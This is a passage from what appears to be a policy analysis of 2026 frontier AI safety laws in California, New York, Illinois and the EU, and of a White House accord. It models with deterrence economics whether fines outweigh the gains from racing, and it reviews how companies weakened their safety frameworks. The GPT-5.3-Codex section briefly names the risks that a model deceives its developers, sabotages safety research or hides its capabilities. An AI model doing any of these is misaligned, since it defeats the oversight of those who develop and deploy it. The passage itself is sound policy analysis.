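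Illinois went further than either state on verification. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. An auditor can examine the evidence behind a published summary, which the public can't. Illinois also sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents to the state's emergency agency and attorney general (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026).

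Illinois's frontier AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers don't have to hire an auditor until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The framework duty also starts then (DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California has passed laws on who may audit AI companies, but they don't require developers to get an audit (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, 2026).

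### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 53 requires these companies to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models trained with fewer operations.

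Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, including by attacking it, to assess and mitigate the systemic risks, to secure the model against theft, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. The duty to mitigate is the biggest difference from the American state laws. If Larkfield published a lax framework and followed it, it would comply with SB 53 but might breach Article 55 by doing too little to reduce the risks. However, the Act doesn't define how much mitigation is enough, so a company and the Commission could argue about it for a long time.

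A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Companies may sign it to show that they comply, and those that don't sign must show it by other means. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the safety chapter, signatories must always examine four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model, within five days, whereas California requires a report of a theft only if it leads to death or injury.

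Signatories also promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This commitment, which also covers training, is the closest any of these instruments comes to a rule about when to stop. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to scrutiny by the Commission's AI Office.

According to DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), most of the American reports are public, while the EU's go mainly to regulators. Regulators can demand more from companies than readers can, but customers and journalists learn less under the EU's approach.

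The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to demand documents, examine models and impose fines only on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. That extra time is of little use to a company like Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old.

### The White House Accord

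The federal government has no comparable law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It is one page long, and Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

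The companies promised four layers of oversight. They will monitor their models for dangerous abilities, in areas such as hacking and biology, during both training and use. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator will each check that the monitoring works, and both will report to an independent committee of the board.

The Accord set no deadlines, but the companies have since agreed some with the administration. By 31 December 2026, each must form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

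Under the Accord, outside auditors are due at these companies a year before Illinois requires them. But the Accord does not set up a common auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both pass audits that examined very different things. The companies plan to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which might make the audits more alike. The Accord provides no penalty if a company misses a deadline.

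| Instrument | Who it covers | What they must do | Does it restrict training or release? | Who enforces it | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework; report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Only if the company's own framework does | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
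| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Publish and follow a framework; report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | Only if the company's own framework does, apart from the filing requirement | State attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for not filing |
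| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours; hire an independent auditor every year | Only if the company's own framework does | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market; stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Document every model; test the riskiest ones, mitigate their risks and report serious incidents | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | European Commission, through its AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
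| White House Accord, signed 29 September 2026 | Six companies that volunteered | Set up internal controls, a safety team, outside audits and a board committee | No | Nobody | None |

### Which of these rules could delay a release?

Most of the provisions require only disclosure. Larkfield could file its statement in New York, send California its quarterly summary and publish a report on its new model without altering the model or the release date. The state laws allow a developer to publish the report on the day of release, so they don't create a waiting period for objections.

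The framework provisions have more force because they turn a company's promises into legal obligations. Suppose Larkfield's framework commits it to withhold any model that can attack a power grid on its own until the company has fixed the problem, but Larkfield releases such a model anyway. Before SB 53, it might have faced only embarrassment. Now California's attorney general can sue it for breaking its own framework, even if no attack happens. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which may or may not be enough to deter a company.

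But Larkfield made that commitment voluntarily and can change it. A large developer that materially alters its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons, and SB 53 does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one. Larkfield could drop the commitment, release the model the next day and publish its reasons three weeks later. The rule may also encourage weaker promises, since it gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer "we will consider further safeguards" to "we will not release". However, Larkfield would have to explain publicly why it had dropped a commitment meant to protect the grid.

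Only the EU has a regulator with the power to take a model off the market. The Commission can demand information under Article 91 of the AI Act. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. Under Article 93 it can then "request" that the company comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

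Even this power can do only so much to slow racing. The Act doesn't make developers wait for approval before release, so the Commission would normally be acting against a model that people already use. An order would apply only in the EU, and the company could go on selling the model elsewhere and training the next one. Each order would also apply to only one company. If the Commission made Larkfield withdraw its model, Denholm would gain Larkfield's European customers and have no new reason to slow down. The threat of an order might still make both companies more careful before a release, but it doesn't set a common limit on how fast they develop models.

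No American official has a similar power under these laws. California's attorney general can recover money for a breach of SB 53, and the New York office can collect penalties and write new reporting rules. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a system for the government to examine frontier models before release, but participation is voluntary. Some proposals go further. Governor Gavin Newsom of California issued an order in September that contemplates a government-verified "kill switch", and in November the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked for federal authority to halt the release of catastrophically risky models.

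### Could federal law override the states?

The US constitution allows Congress to override state laws (preemption). As of the start of December 2026, Congress had not overridden the states' AI safety laws. SB 53 would give way to a federal law that overrode it, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

President Trump first tried to act without Congress, ordering federal agencies on 11 December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one relied on legal challenges and the threat of lost funding. The Commerce Department was to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. By June 2026 the push had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI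 Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Congress has also been reluctant to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against an earlier attempt in July 2025 (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress again, this time to declare that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". Under this proposal, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and the safety of children (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026).

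Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, followed with a draft on 4 June. It would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI but left states free to regulate how people use it. It would also have imposed federal duties with stricter enforcement than any state's. Licensed auditors would have inspected large developers every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems, and penalties would have reached $1 million per violation per day. A 90-day breach could have cost $90 million under the draft, compared with $1 million in California if a court treated it as one violation. Preempting state laws would therefore not necessarily have weakened regulation, although the freeze and the federal transparency and audit duties would all have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them.

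Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, would require safety plans, incident reports and outside reviews, and that it was still waiting for a committee hearing. Trahan's office said at the time that the package would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

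The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. States could still set stricter rules, so the federal rules would be a minimum for every developer. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. Unless Congress acts first, New York's and Illinois's laws will take effect on 1 January as planned.

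## When does a penalty outweigh the gain from moving fast?

At Anthropic's current rate of revenue, the EU AI Act's maximum fine for breaking its rules on general-purpose models would be about two thousand times the most California can seek for one violation of SB 53. Whether either penalty changes a company's behaviour depends on what the company would gain by breaking the rule and how likely the regulator is to catch it.

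The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of this calculation. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats an offence as a choice like any other. People break the law if they expect to do better that way than by using their time and money on something else. Offenders need not have unusual motives, since differences in costs and benefits are enough to explain why some people offend and others don't. Becker writes the expected value of an offence as

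p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the probability of punishment, f is the punishment expressed in money, Y is what the offender gets from the offence, and U measures how much the offender values a given sum. For a company that cares only about the average outcome, the formula reduces to Y − p × f. If G is the extra amount that the company makes by breaking the rule instead of obeying it, then breach pays when

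G > p × f

The right-hand side is the expected penalty.

### Real penalties in the formula

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, has grown to Anthropic's size and has revenue of $17 billion a quarter, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Its annual turnover would be $68 billion, and 3% of that is $2.04 billion, or eleven days' revenue.

Suppose also that a breach has a one-in-four chance of leading to the maximum fine, as it would if the regulator had a 50% chance of discovering the breach and then a 50% chance of imposing the full amount. A breach that lets Larkfield release its model a month early is profitable if the month's lead is worth more than the expected penalty.

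| Penalty | Maximum | Time Larkfield needs to earn it | Expected penalty at one in four | Share of a month's revenue above which breach pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes | $250,000 | 0.004% |
| New York, a repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes | $750,000 | 0.013% |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $2.04 billion | 11 days | $510 million | 9% |

Anthropic's growth gives a rough idea of what a month is worth. Its revenue rose from 11.6 billion to 17 billion dollars in one quarter, or about 14% a month. If a month's delay set Larkfield's growth back by a month, it would lose about 12% of its revenue, or 680 million dollars, in every month until it caught up. One month of that loss would exceed the EU's expected penalty. But if half the extra revenue went on the computing needed to serve the extra customers, the lead would have to last six weeks before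 breaking the rules became profitable. The EU's fine is therefore large enough to affect the decision, while California's is far too small to matter by itself.

Fines also lag behind growth, because the AI Act bases the maximum on turnover in the preceding financial year. A year ago Anthropic earned 1.4 billion dollars a quarter. The maximum fine on four such quarters would be 168 million dollars, less than the company now earns in a day.

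The stakes look much larger if one company may end up with most of the market. In Gan's model, each month of lead adds roughly 1.8 percentage points to a developer's chance of winning half of the industry's value. If the industry were worth only the $2 trillion at which investors valued Anthropic, a month's lead would be worth about $18 billion, nine times the EU's maximum fine. This figure is only illustrative because it depends on Gan's assumptions. But a company that thinks it is competing for a prize that large has little reason to fear a fine based on this year's sales.

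### Raising the size or the chance of a fine

Rearranging the formula shows that the fine must exceed G divided by p. If Larkfield gains 680 million dollars from a breach and has a one-in-four chance of being fined, the fine must exceed 2.7 billion dollars, or 4% of its turnover. If the chance is one in ten, the fine must exceed 6.8 billion dollars.

The expected penalty is its size multiplied by the probability of being punished, so a government could save money on inspectors by punishing rarely and very heavily. Becker shows that this is the cheapest policy if offenders are indifferent to risk, but not if they enjoy it, because raising the probability of punishment then deters them more than raising its size by the same proportion. He notes that people with experience of the courts commonly think probability matters more, which in his model implies that offenders like risk. Nobody has shown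 that this is true of the people who run AI companies, but founders who have bet hundreds of billions of dollars on future demand probably don't shy away from risk.

Legal caps rule out rare, enormous fines. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* bases SB 53's penalties on the severity of the violation and limits them to $1 million. If a breach is worth more than that to Larkfield, the company still profits from it even when a fine is certain.

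Counting each day of a breach as a new violation would help. Another California statute on AI transparency does this, with a penalty of $5,000 per violation (California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*), but SB 53's penalty clause has no such wording. Even if a court counted days under SB 53, a million dollars a day would be about half of one percent of Larkfield's revenue. The state could also tie the penalty to the gain. California's *Financial Code section 5310* lets some penalties rise to the amount the violator made from the violation. But a penalty equal to the gain deters only if it is certain. If the chance of being penalized is one in four, the company still expects to keep three quarters of what it made.

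The probability of a penalty depends on who can bring a case and what they know. Only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, and only large developers are liable for them. Members of the public cannot sue over a breach, though safety staff can sue if their employer retaliates against them, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). If the attorney general has other priorities, the probability is close to zero, whatever penalty the statute allows.

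The EU has tried to improve its chances of detecting violations. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel through which engineers, contractors and compliance staff can report a developer to the Commission's AI Office and answer its follow-up questions. Companies that build products on another company's model can also complain about its developer, though not anonymously. They may know a lot about how the model behaves, but they depend on the company they would be reporting.

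### When the harm is larger than the company

The fines above punish a breach of the rules, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A government could instead make developers pay for the harm they cause, and then it wouldn't have to specify the right precautions. If Larkfield had to pay for every accident in full, it would take every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented.

This reasoning fails when the harm exceeds what the company owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility can lose only its $100 million. It may therefore build a plant it shouldn't, and then spend too little on safety. Lawyers call a party that can't pay what it owes "judgment proof".

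In Shavell's model, the best level of care minimises the cost of care plus the probability of an accident times the harm. When the harm exceeds a company's assets, a company indifferent to risk counts only its assets in place of the harm. Suppose Larkfield is worth $2 trillion, and a catastrophe involving its model kills a million people. If a court would award $10 million for each death, the harm totals $10 trillion. A precaution that cuts the chance of this catastrophe by one percentage point prevents $100 billion of expected harm but saves Larkfield only $20 billion. If the precaution costs $50 billion, Larkfield won't buy it.

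Even the 20 billion overstates what victims could collect, because Larkfield's shares would lose much of their value after such an accident. For a company of Anthropic's size, a closer estimate is its cash and short-term investments, which for Anthropic are about 132 billion dollars. And if the catastrophe would destroy Larkfield anyway, the threat of a lawsuit adds nothing to whatever fear of ruin its managers already have.

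Shavell finds that the problem is smaller when a company is liable only for carelessness. A company that takes the required care owes nothing if an accident happens, so it may take that care even though it could never pay for the accident. For frontier AI, however, courts would first have to decide what care is required, and developers themselves disagree about which tests are adequate.

Fines for breaking safety rules avoid part of the difficulty because they can be far smaller than the cost of a catastrophe. To deter Larkfield from skipping a test, a fine only has to outweigh what Larkfield gains by skipping it. Shavell lists direct regulation of this kind among the remedies, along with compulsory insurance, minimum assets, liability for parent companies and criminal punishment. Shavell cautions that how well regulation works depends on the regulator's ability to write suitable rules, and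 that a company that follows the rules does not pay for the danger that remains.

### Late fines and gains other than money

A fine paid three years after the breach costs the company less in today's money, so it deters less. If Larkfield can earn 10% a year on its money, an expected penalty of 510 million dollars due in three years is equivalent to about 383 million today. Growth weakens the deterrent further, because revenue from an early release pays for computing power and staff in the meantime. In Gan's example, the dangerous part of the race lasts 18 months, so a three-year case would end after somebody had won, and the winner could pay the fine out of the prize.

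Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year of EU enforcement, Help Net Security reports. He compares this with the early enforcement of the EU's privacy and cybersecurity laws. This is one vendor's forecast, but if it is right, a company deciding now whether to comply should assume the chance of the maximum fine is well below one in four.

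Becker's formula covers motives other than money, because Y includes what Becker calls "psychic" income, but a regulator can't measure that income. Suppose Larkfield's founder believes that Denholm, its rival, would be reckless with the most powerful system, and the founder would give up 5 billion dollars of the company's money to stop Denholm building it first. No fine allowed under present law outweighs that, and paying one could even make the founder feel noble. Restraining Denholm would do more than fining Larkfield, because the founder would then have less to fear from waiting.

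### Prices and sanctions

So far we have treated a fine as just a cost. *Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of payment to the state. People pay a price to do something permitted, such as parking at a meter, and a sanction for doing something forbidden, such as parking in front of a fire station. The amounts may be the same, but the driver who pays the meter has done nothing wrong.

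Cooter argues that if officials can measure the harm an activity does but don't know how much of it people should do, they should charge a price equal to the harm and let people decide. If officials know what people ought to do but can't measure the harm, they should set a standard and attach a sanction large enough that almost nobody prefers to break it. Because the cost jumps when someone breaks the standard, small errors in the size of the sanction don't matter much. Nobody can put a reliable figure on the harm from releasing an untested frontier model, so on this argument AI safety needs sanctions. SB 53's penalty is legally a sanction, but it amounts to only eight minutes of revenue, so a company could treat it as a price.

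*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) tested the effect of a small fine at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, from January to June 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four in the afternoon, but some came late and a teacher had to stay behind. The contract set no penalty for lateness. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks. Then six centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents at least ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. For comparison, the monthly fee was 1,400 shekels, and a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. After twelve weeks the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

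| Average late collections per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, with the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centres that introduced a fine, and it stayed high after they dropped it. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and can't decide between them. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher's kindness until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Or the fine may have shown parents how mild the punishment was. A parent who was often late might have worried that the centre would expel the child, but could now conclude that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen.

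The experiment is a poor guide to what a frontier developer will do. It covered ten centres in one city, the fine was tiny, and the parents knew the staff would notice if they were late. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. Some American centres charge much more, in proportion to the delay, and seem to have few late parents. The effect may also be fragile. In later online surveys describing the same situation, people said a fine would make them more punctual, and they went back to their earlier answers once it was removed.

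The explanation about information fits companies better than the one about guilt. Before SB 53, a developer that broke its published safety framework could not know how the public or the legislature would react. Now it knows that the civil penalty is capped at $1 million. A company that had imagined something worse might become less careful. Unlike the parents, though, a developer knows that the legislature can raise the penalty after a scandal, and it also has to worry about how its customers and staff might react to a finding that it broke the law.

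### Sanctions that a company cannot simply pay

An order to withdraw a model takes away what the company broke the rule to get. The better the model is selling, the more the company loses, so the regulator doesn't have to estimate what the breach was worth. Suppose Larkfield makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, or about 37 million dollars a day. An order that stopped all of those sales would cost it as much as the maximum fine after 55 days. Weijdema thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance could hurt more than a one-time penalty.

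The EU's power to have a model withdrawn is weaker than it sounds. Before requesting a withdrawal, the Commission can open a structured dialogue under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, in which the developer may offer to reduce the risk in some other way. That makes sense if the fault is easy to fix, but the model can stay on sale while they talk. The penalty for refusing to withdraw is also a fine, which a developer can weigh against the profit it would lose. If Larkfield expected to lose more than 2 billion dollars of profit by withdrawing, and expected only one fine, it could in theory refuse and pay. But openly defying the Commission would probably cost it more than that in other ways.

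A very severe sanction can also lower the chance that anyone imposes it. Becker mentions that judges and juries may be reluctant to convict when the punishment is heavy. A regulator might hesitate, for good reasons, to withdraw a model that hospitals, schools and businesses had built into their work, and a developer could count on that.

A licensing rule requires a company to persuade the regulator before it releases a model. A slow review would therefore delay Larkfield, whereas a slow investigation after release would not. Larkfield couldn't hide an unlicensed release the way it can hide a skipped test. A month's suspension that stopped all sales would cost it about 5.7 billion dollars in revenue, so even a one-in-four chance of one has an expected cost nearly three times the EU's expected fine. Larkfield also has less to fear from waiting if Denholm needs a licence too.

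Licensing has a weakness that Shavell found in safety regulation generally. The regulator must know which tests matter and be able to tell a thorough test from a careless one, but the best-informed people mostly work for the companies applying. A licence for release also would not restrict training, so to slow the race the government would have to license or limit training too.

Personal liability penalises the people who make the decision. When a company pays a fine, its shareholders bear the cost, and the executive who ordered the early release may keep a bonus for it. But the company can't serve a prison sentence on the executive's behalf. Becker counts lost earnings as well as lost freedom as part of the punishment, so prison is a heavier penalty for people with high incomes. It could also deter a founder who doesn't care about money, because leading an AI company from prison is difficult.

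California already threatens managers in other fields with fines and prison. FindLaw's *California’s AB 1127*, a hostile commentary on a workplace-safety law, reports that the law allowed fines of up to $250,000 and prison terms of up to four years for individual managers and supervisors. But punishing individuals has drawbacks. Prosecutors have to show who knew what, which is hard when dozens of people sign off a release, and executives who fear prison may prefer that nobody writes down their doubts. Shavell also recommends criminal punishment only with the reservation that it is expensive for society.

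SB 53's civil penalties apply only to companies. California's antitrust law now carries criminal fines of up to $6 million per violation for corporations and $1 million for individuals, according to the State AG Report's *New California Law Increases Antitrust Penalties*. An executive convicted of illegally agreeing with rivals to slow down could therefore face a personal fine as large as SB 53's maximum penalty for a company that breaks one of its safety promises.

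## What have AI companies done since the rules took effect?

Most penalties under the laws now in force are tiny compared with the value of a month's lead over competitors, so the laws would have changed very little if frontier developers responded only to fines. The companies' record since 2025 partly fits that prediction. They have rewritten their safety frameworks, often to promise less. But OpenAI and Anthropic have reported some of their accidents to European officials, as the AI Act requires, and OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks, which no law required.

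### What the companies promise

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a company worried about a lawsuit can either keep its commitments or make them easier to meet. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how these commitments have changed. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from the seven developers that had published more than one.

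The study breaks each framework into commitments, meaning statements in which the company binds itself to do something, whether with "must" or only with "may". A change to a commitment is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the company will disclose, or what happens as a result. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made a typical change to one of its danger thresholds, the one for AI that speeds up AI research. The old version gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example of crossing the threshold. The new version has only "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and without the number an outsider can hardly show that a model has crossed it. In its announcement, Google DeepMind described its capability levels as "sharpened".

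The comparison covered 710 commitments, old and new. The companies materially changed 306 of the old ones, and in 230 of those cases (75%) they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The frameworks still grew, because the companies also added 173 new commitments. If those additions count as changes, the 75% share falls to a little under half.

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn of each change and its direction. For 64% of material changes, they would not. In about half of those cases the account mentioned the general area without explaining what had changed, and in the rest it did not mention the change at all. The accounts failed to identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. These figures exclude xAI, which published no account of any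 of its four revisions.

| Revision | Commitments weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Changes the company's account did not identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before SB 53 took effect** | | | | |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| xAI, three revisions in 2025 | 19 | 13 | 12 | No account |
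| **After SB 53 took effect** | | | | |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver (South Korea), 2024 version to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account |

SB 53 requires large developers to give reasons for material changes, but the share of unidentified changes was 60% before the law took effect and 67% after. These figures cover only three revisions on one side of that date and five on the other, so the rise means little, though there is no sign of a fall. A company can satisfy the rule by explaining in general terms why it revised the document. Zhu proposes that the law require a list of each material change and its direction, which a marked-up copy would largely supply.

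The table also contains some evidence that SB 53, which lists ten subjects a framework must cover, made companies promise more. They added 121 commitments in the six revisions after the law took effect, compared with 52 in the six before. Meta alone added 57 of the 121 in 2026, more than doubling the 49 already in its framework. In July 2025, it had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, had complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). Meta could refuse a voluntary code but not SB 53, so the law is a plausible reason for the additions. But Meta chose the wording itself and may have written down things it already did.

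Zhu's numbers need some care because language models did much of the coding. A version of Claude made the first pass, and Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries individually and a sample of the rest. Claude repeated the coding three times, which led Zhu to re-examine 249 entries and correct many of them. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50. They nearly always agreed with Zhu on whether a commitment had weakened. On whether the company had announced the change, agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were over whether an announcement was full or partial. The finding that most changes weakened commitments is therefore firmer than the 64% figure. No other person has coded the material independently, and a model made by Anthropic helped code Anthropic's commitments,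 though the results do not favour Anthropic.

Zhu measured the wording of companies' promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

Some of the new wording refers directly to competitors. OpenAI's second framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider, when deciding whether to release a model, how much risk the model would add beyond what rivals' models already pose. Both changes came before SB 53 took effect and made the frameworks binding.

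### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the largest revision. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause even if other companies did not. It separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds a roadmap of safety goals, and Anthropic will publicly grade its own progress on them.

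Anthropic's main reason was that a company that slows down alone falls behind, the same problem Larkfield and Denholm face. There was also a practical difficulty, because some safeguards for the most dangerous models, such as protecting them from a determined foreign intelligence service, may be beyond any company without government help.

Zhu found that Anthropic's account of the revision explained at length why the company had loosened its unilateral promises, but did not mention 27 of the 86 material changes even in general terms. One of the 27 removed a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of five other revisions, but not of this one.

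Competition explains this revision better than law, publicity or fear of the technology. Fear of the technology presumably motivated the original promise, but Anthropic said it dropped the promise because rivals had not made the same one. SB 53 may have added urgency, since breaking the promise could have led to a lawsuit from 1 January, and Anthropic withdrew it eight weeks later. However, the old policy already allowed for revision if other developers did not follow, and a $1 million penalty would have mattered little to a company of Anthropic's size. There is no direct evidence that the law prompted the change, and it did not prevent the change either, because it lets developers loosen their frameworks.

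The law has much more obviously shaped another Anthropic document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which dates from December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic promises in it to provide a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update, in wording that Zhu describes as almost identical to the statute's. Anthropic also moved its security-audit commitments into the framework from its Responsible Scaling Policy. By July 2026 it had produced four versions and taken down the first three, so readers can see its list of changes but cannot check it against the old texts. Anthropic is very unlikely to have written the document in that form without SB 53. It is harder to tell whether the law changed anything about the company's security, because the audit commitments already existed.

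### The first test of SB 53

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, hoping to regain the lead in AI coding. Sam Altman said it was the first OpenAI model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. At that level, the framework requires special safeguards designed to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If the allegation is true, OpenAI broke its own framework, which has been a breach of California law since January.

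OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

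Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that he did not think the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already ranked first in tests of long independent tasks. It added that if OpenAI found its own rules unclear, it should have clarified them before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, thought the apparent breach was especially embarrassing because SB 53 lets companies write their own rules and change them.

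California's attorney general took no public action. The office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. Such secrecy is normal and may protect a case, but it weakens deterrence because other developers learn nothing about how strictly the state will interpret a framework.

OpenAI's desire to catch up in coding best explains when it released the model. The law changed the dispute that followed, because OpenAI had to defend a legal interpretation, which it did by citing a sentence in its safety report. Before 2026, the Midas Project could have accused OpenAI only of breaking its word. Companies that watched the dispute have good reason to draft their frameworks more precisely, but they could also respond by drafting them more loosely, as Google DeepMind had already done with its research threshold.

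### Accidents, and who hears about them

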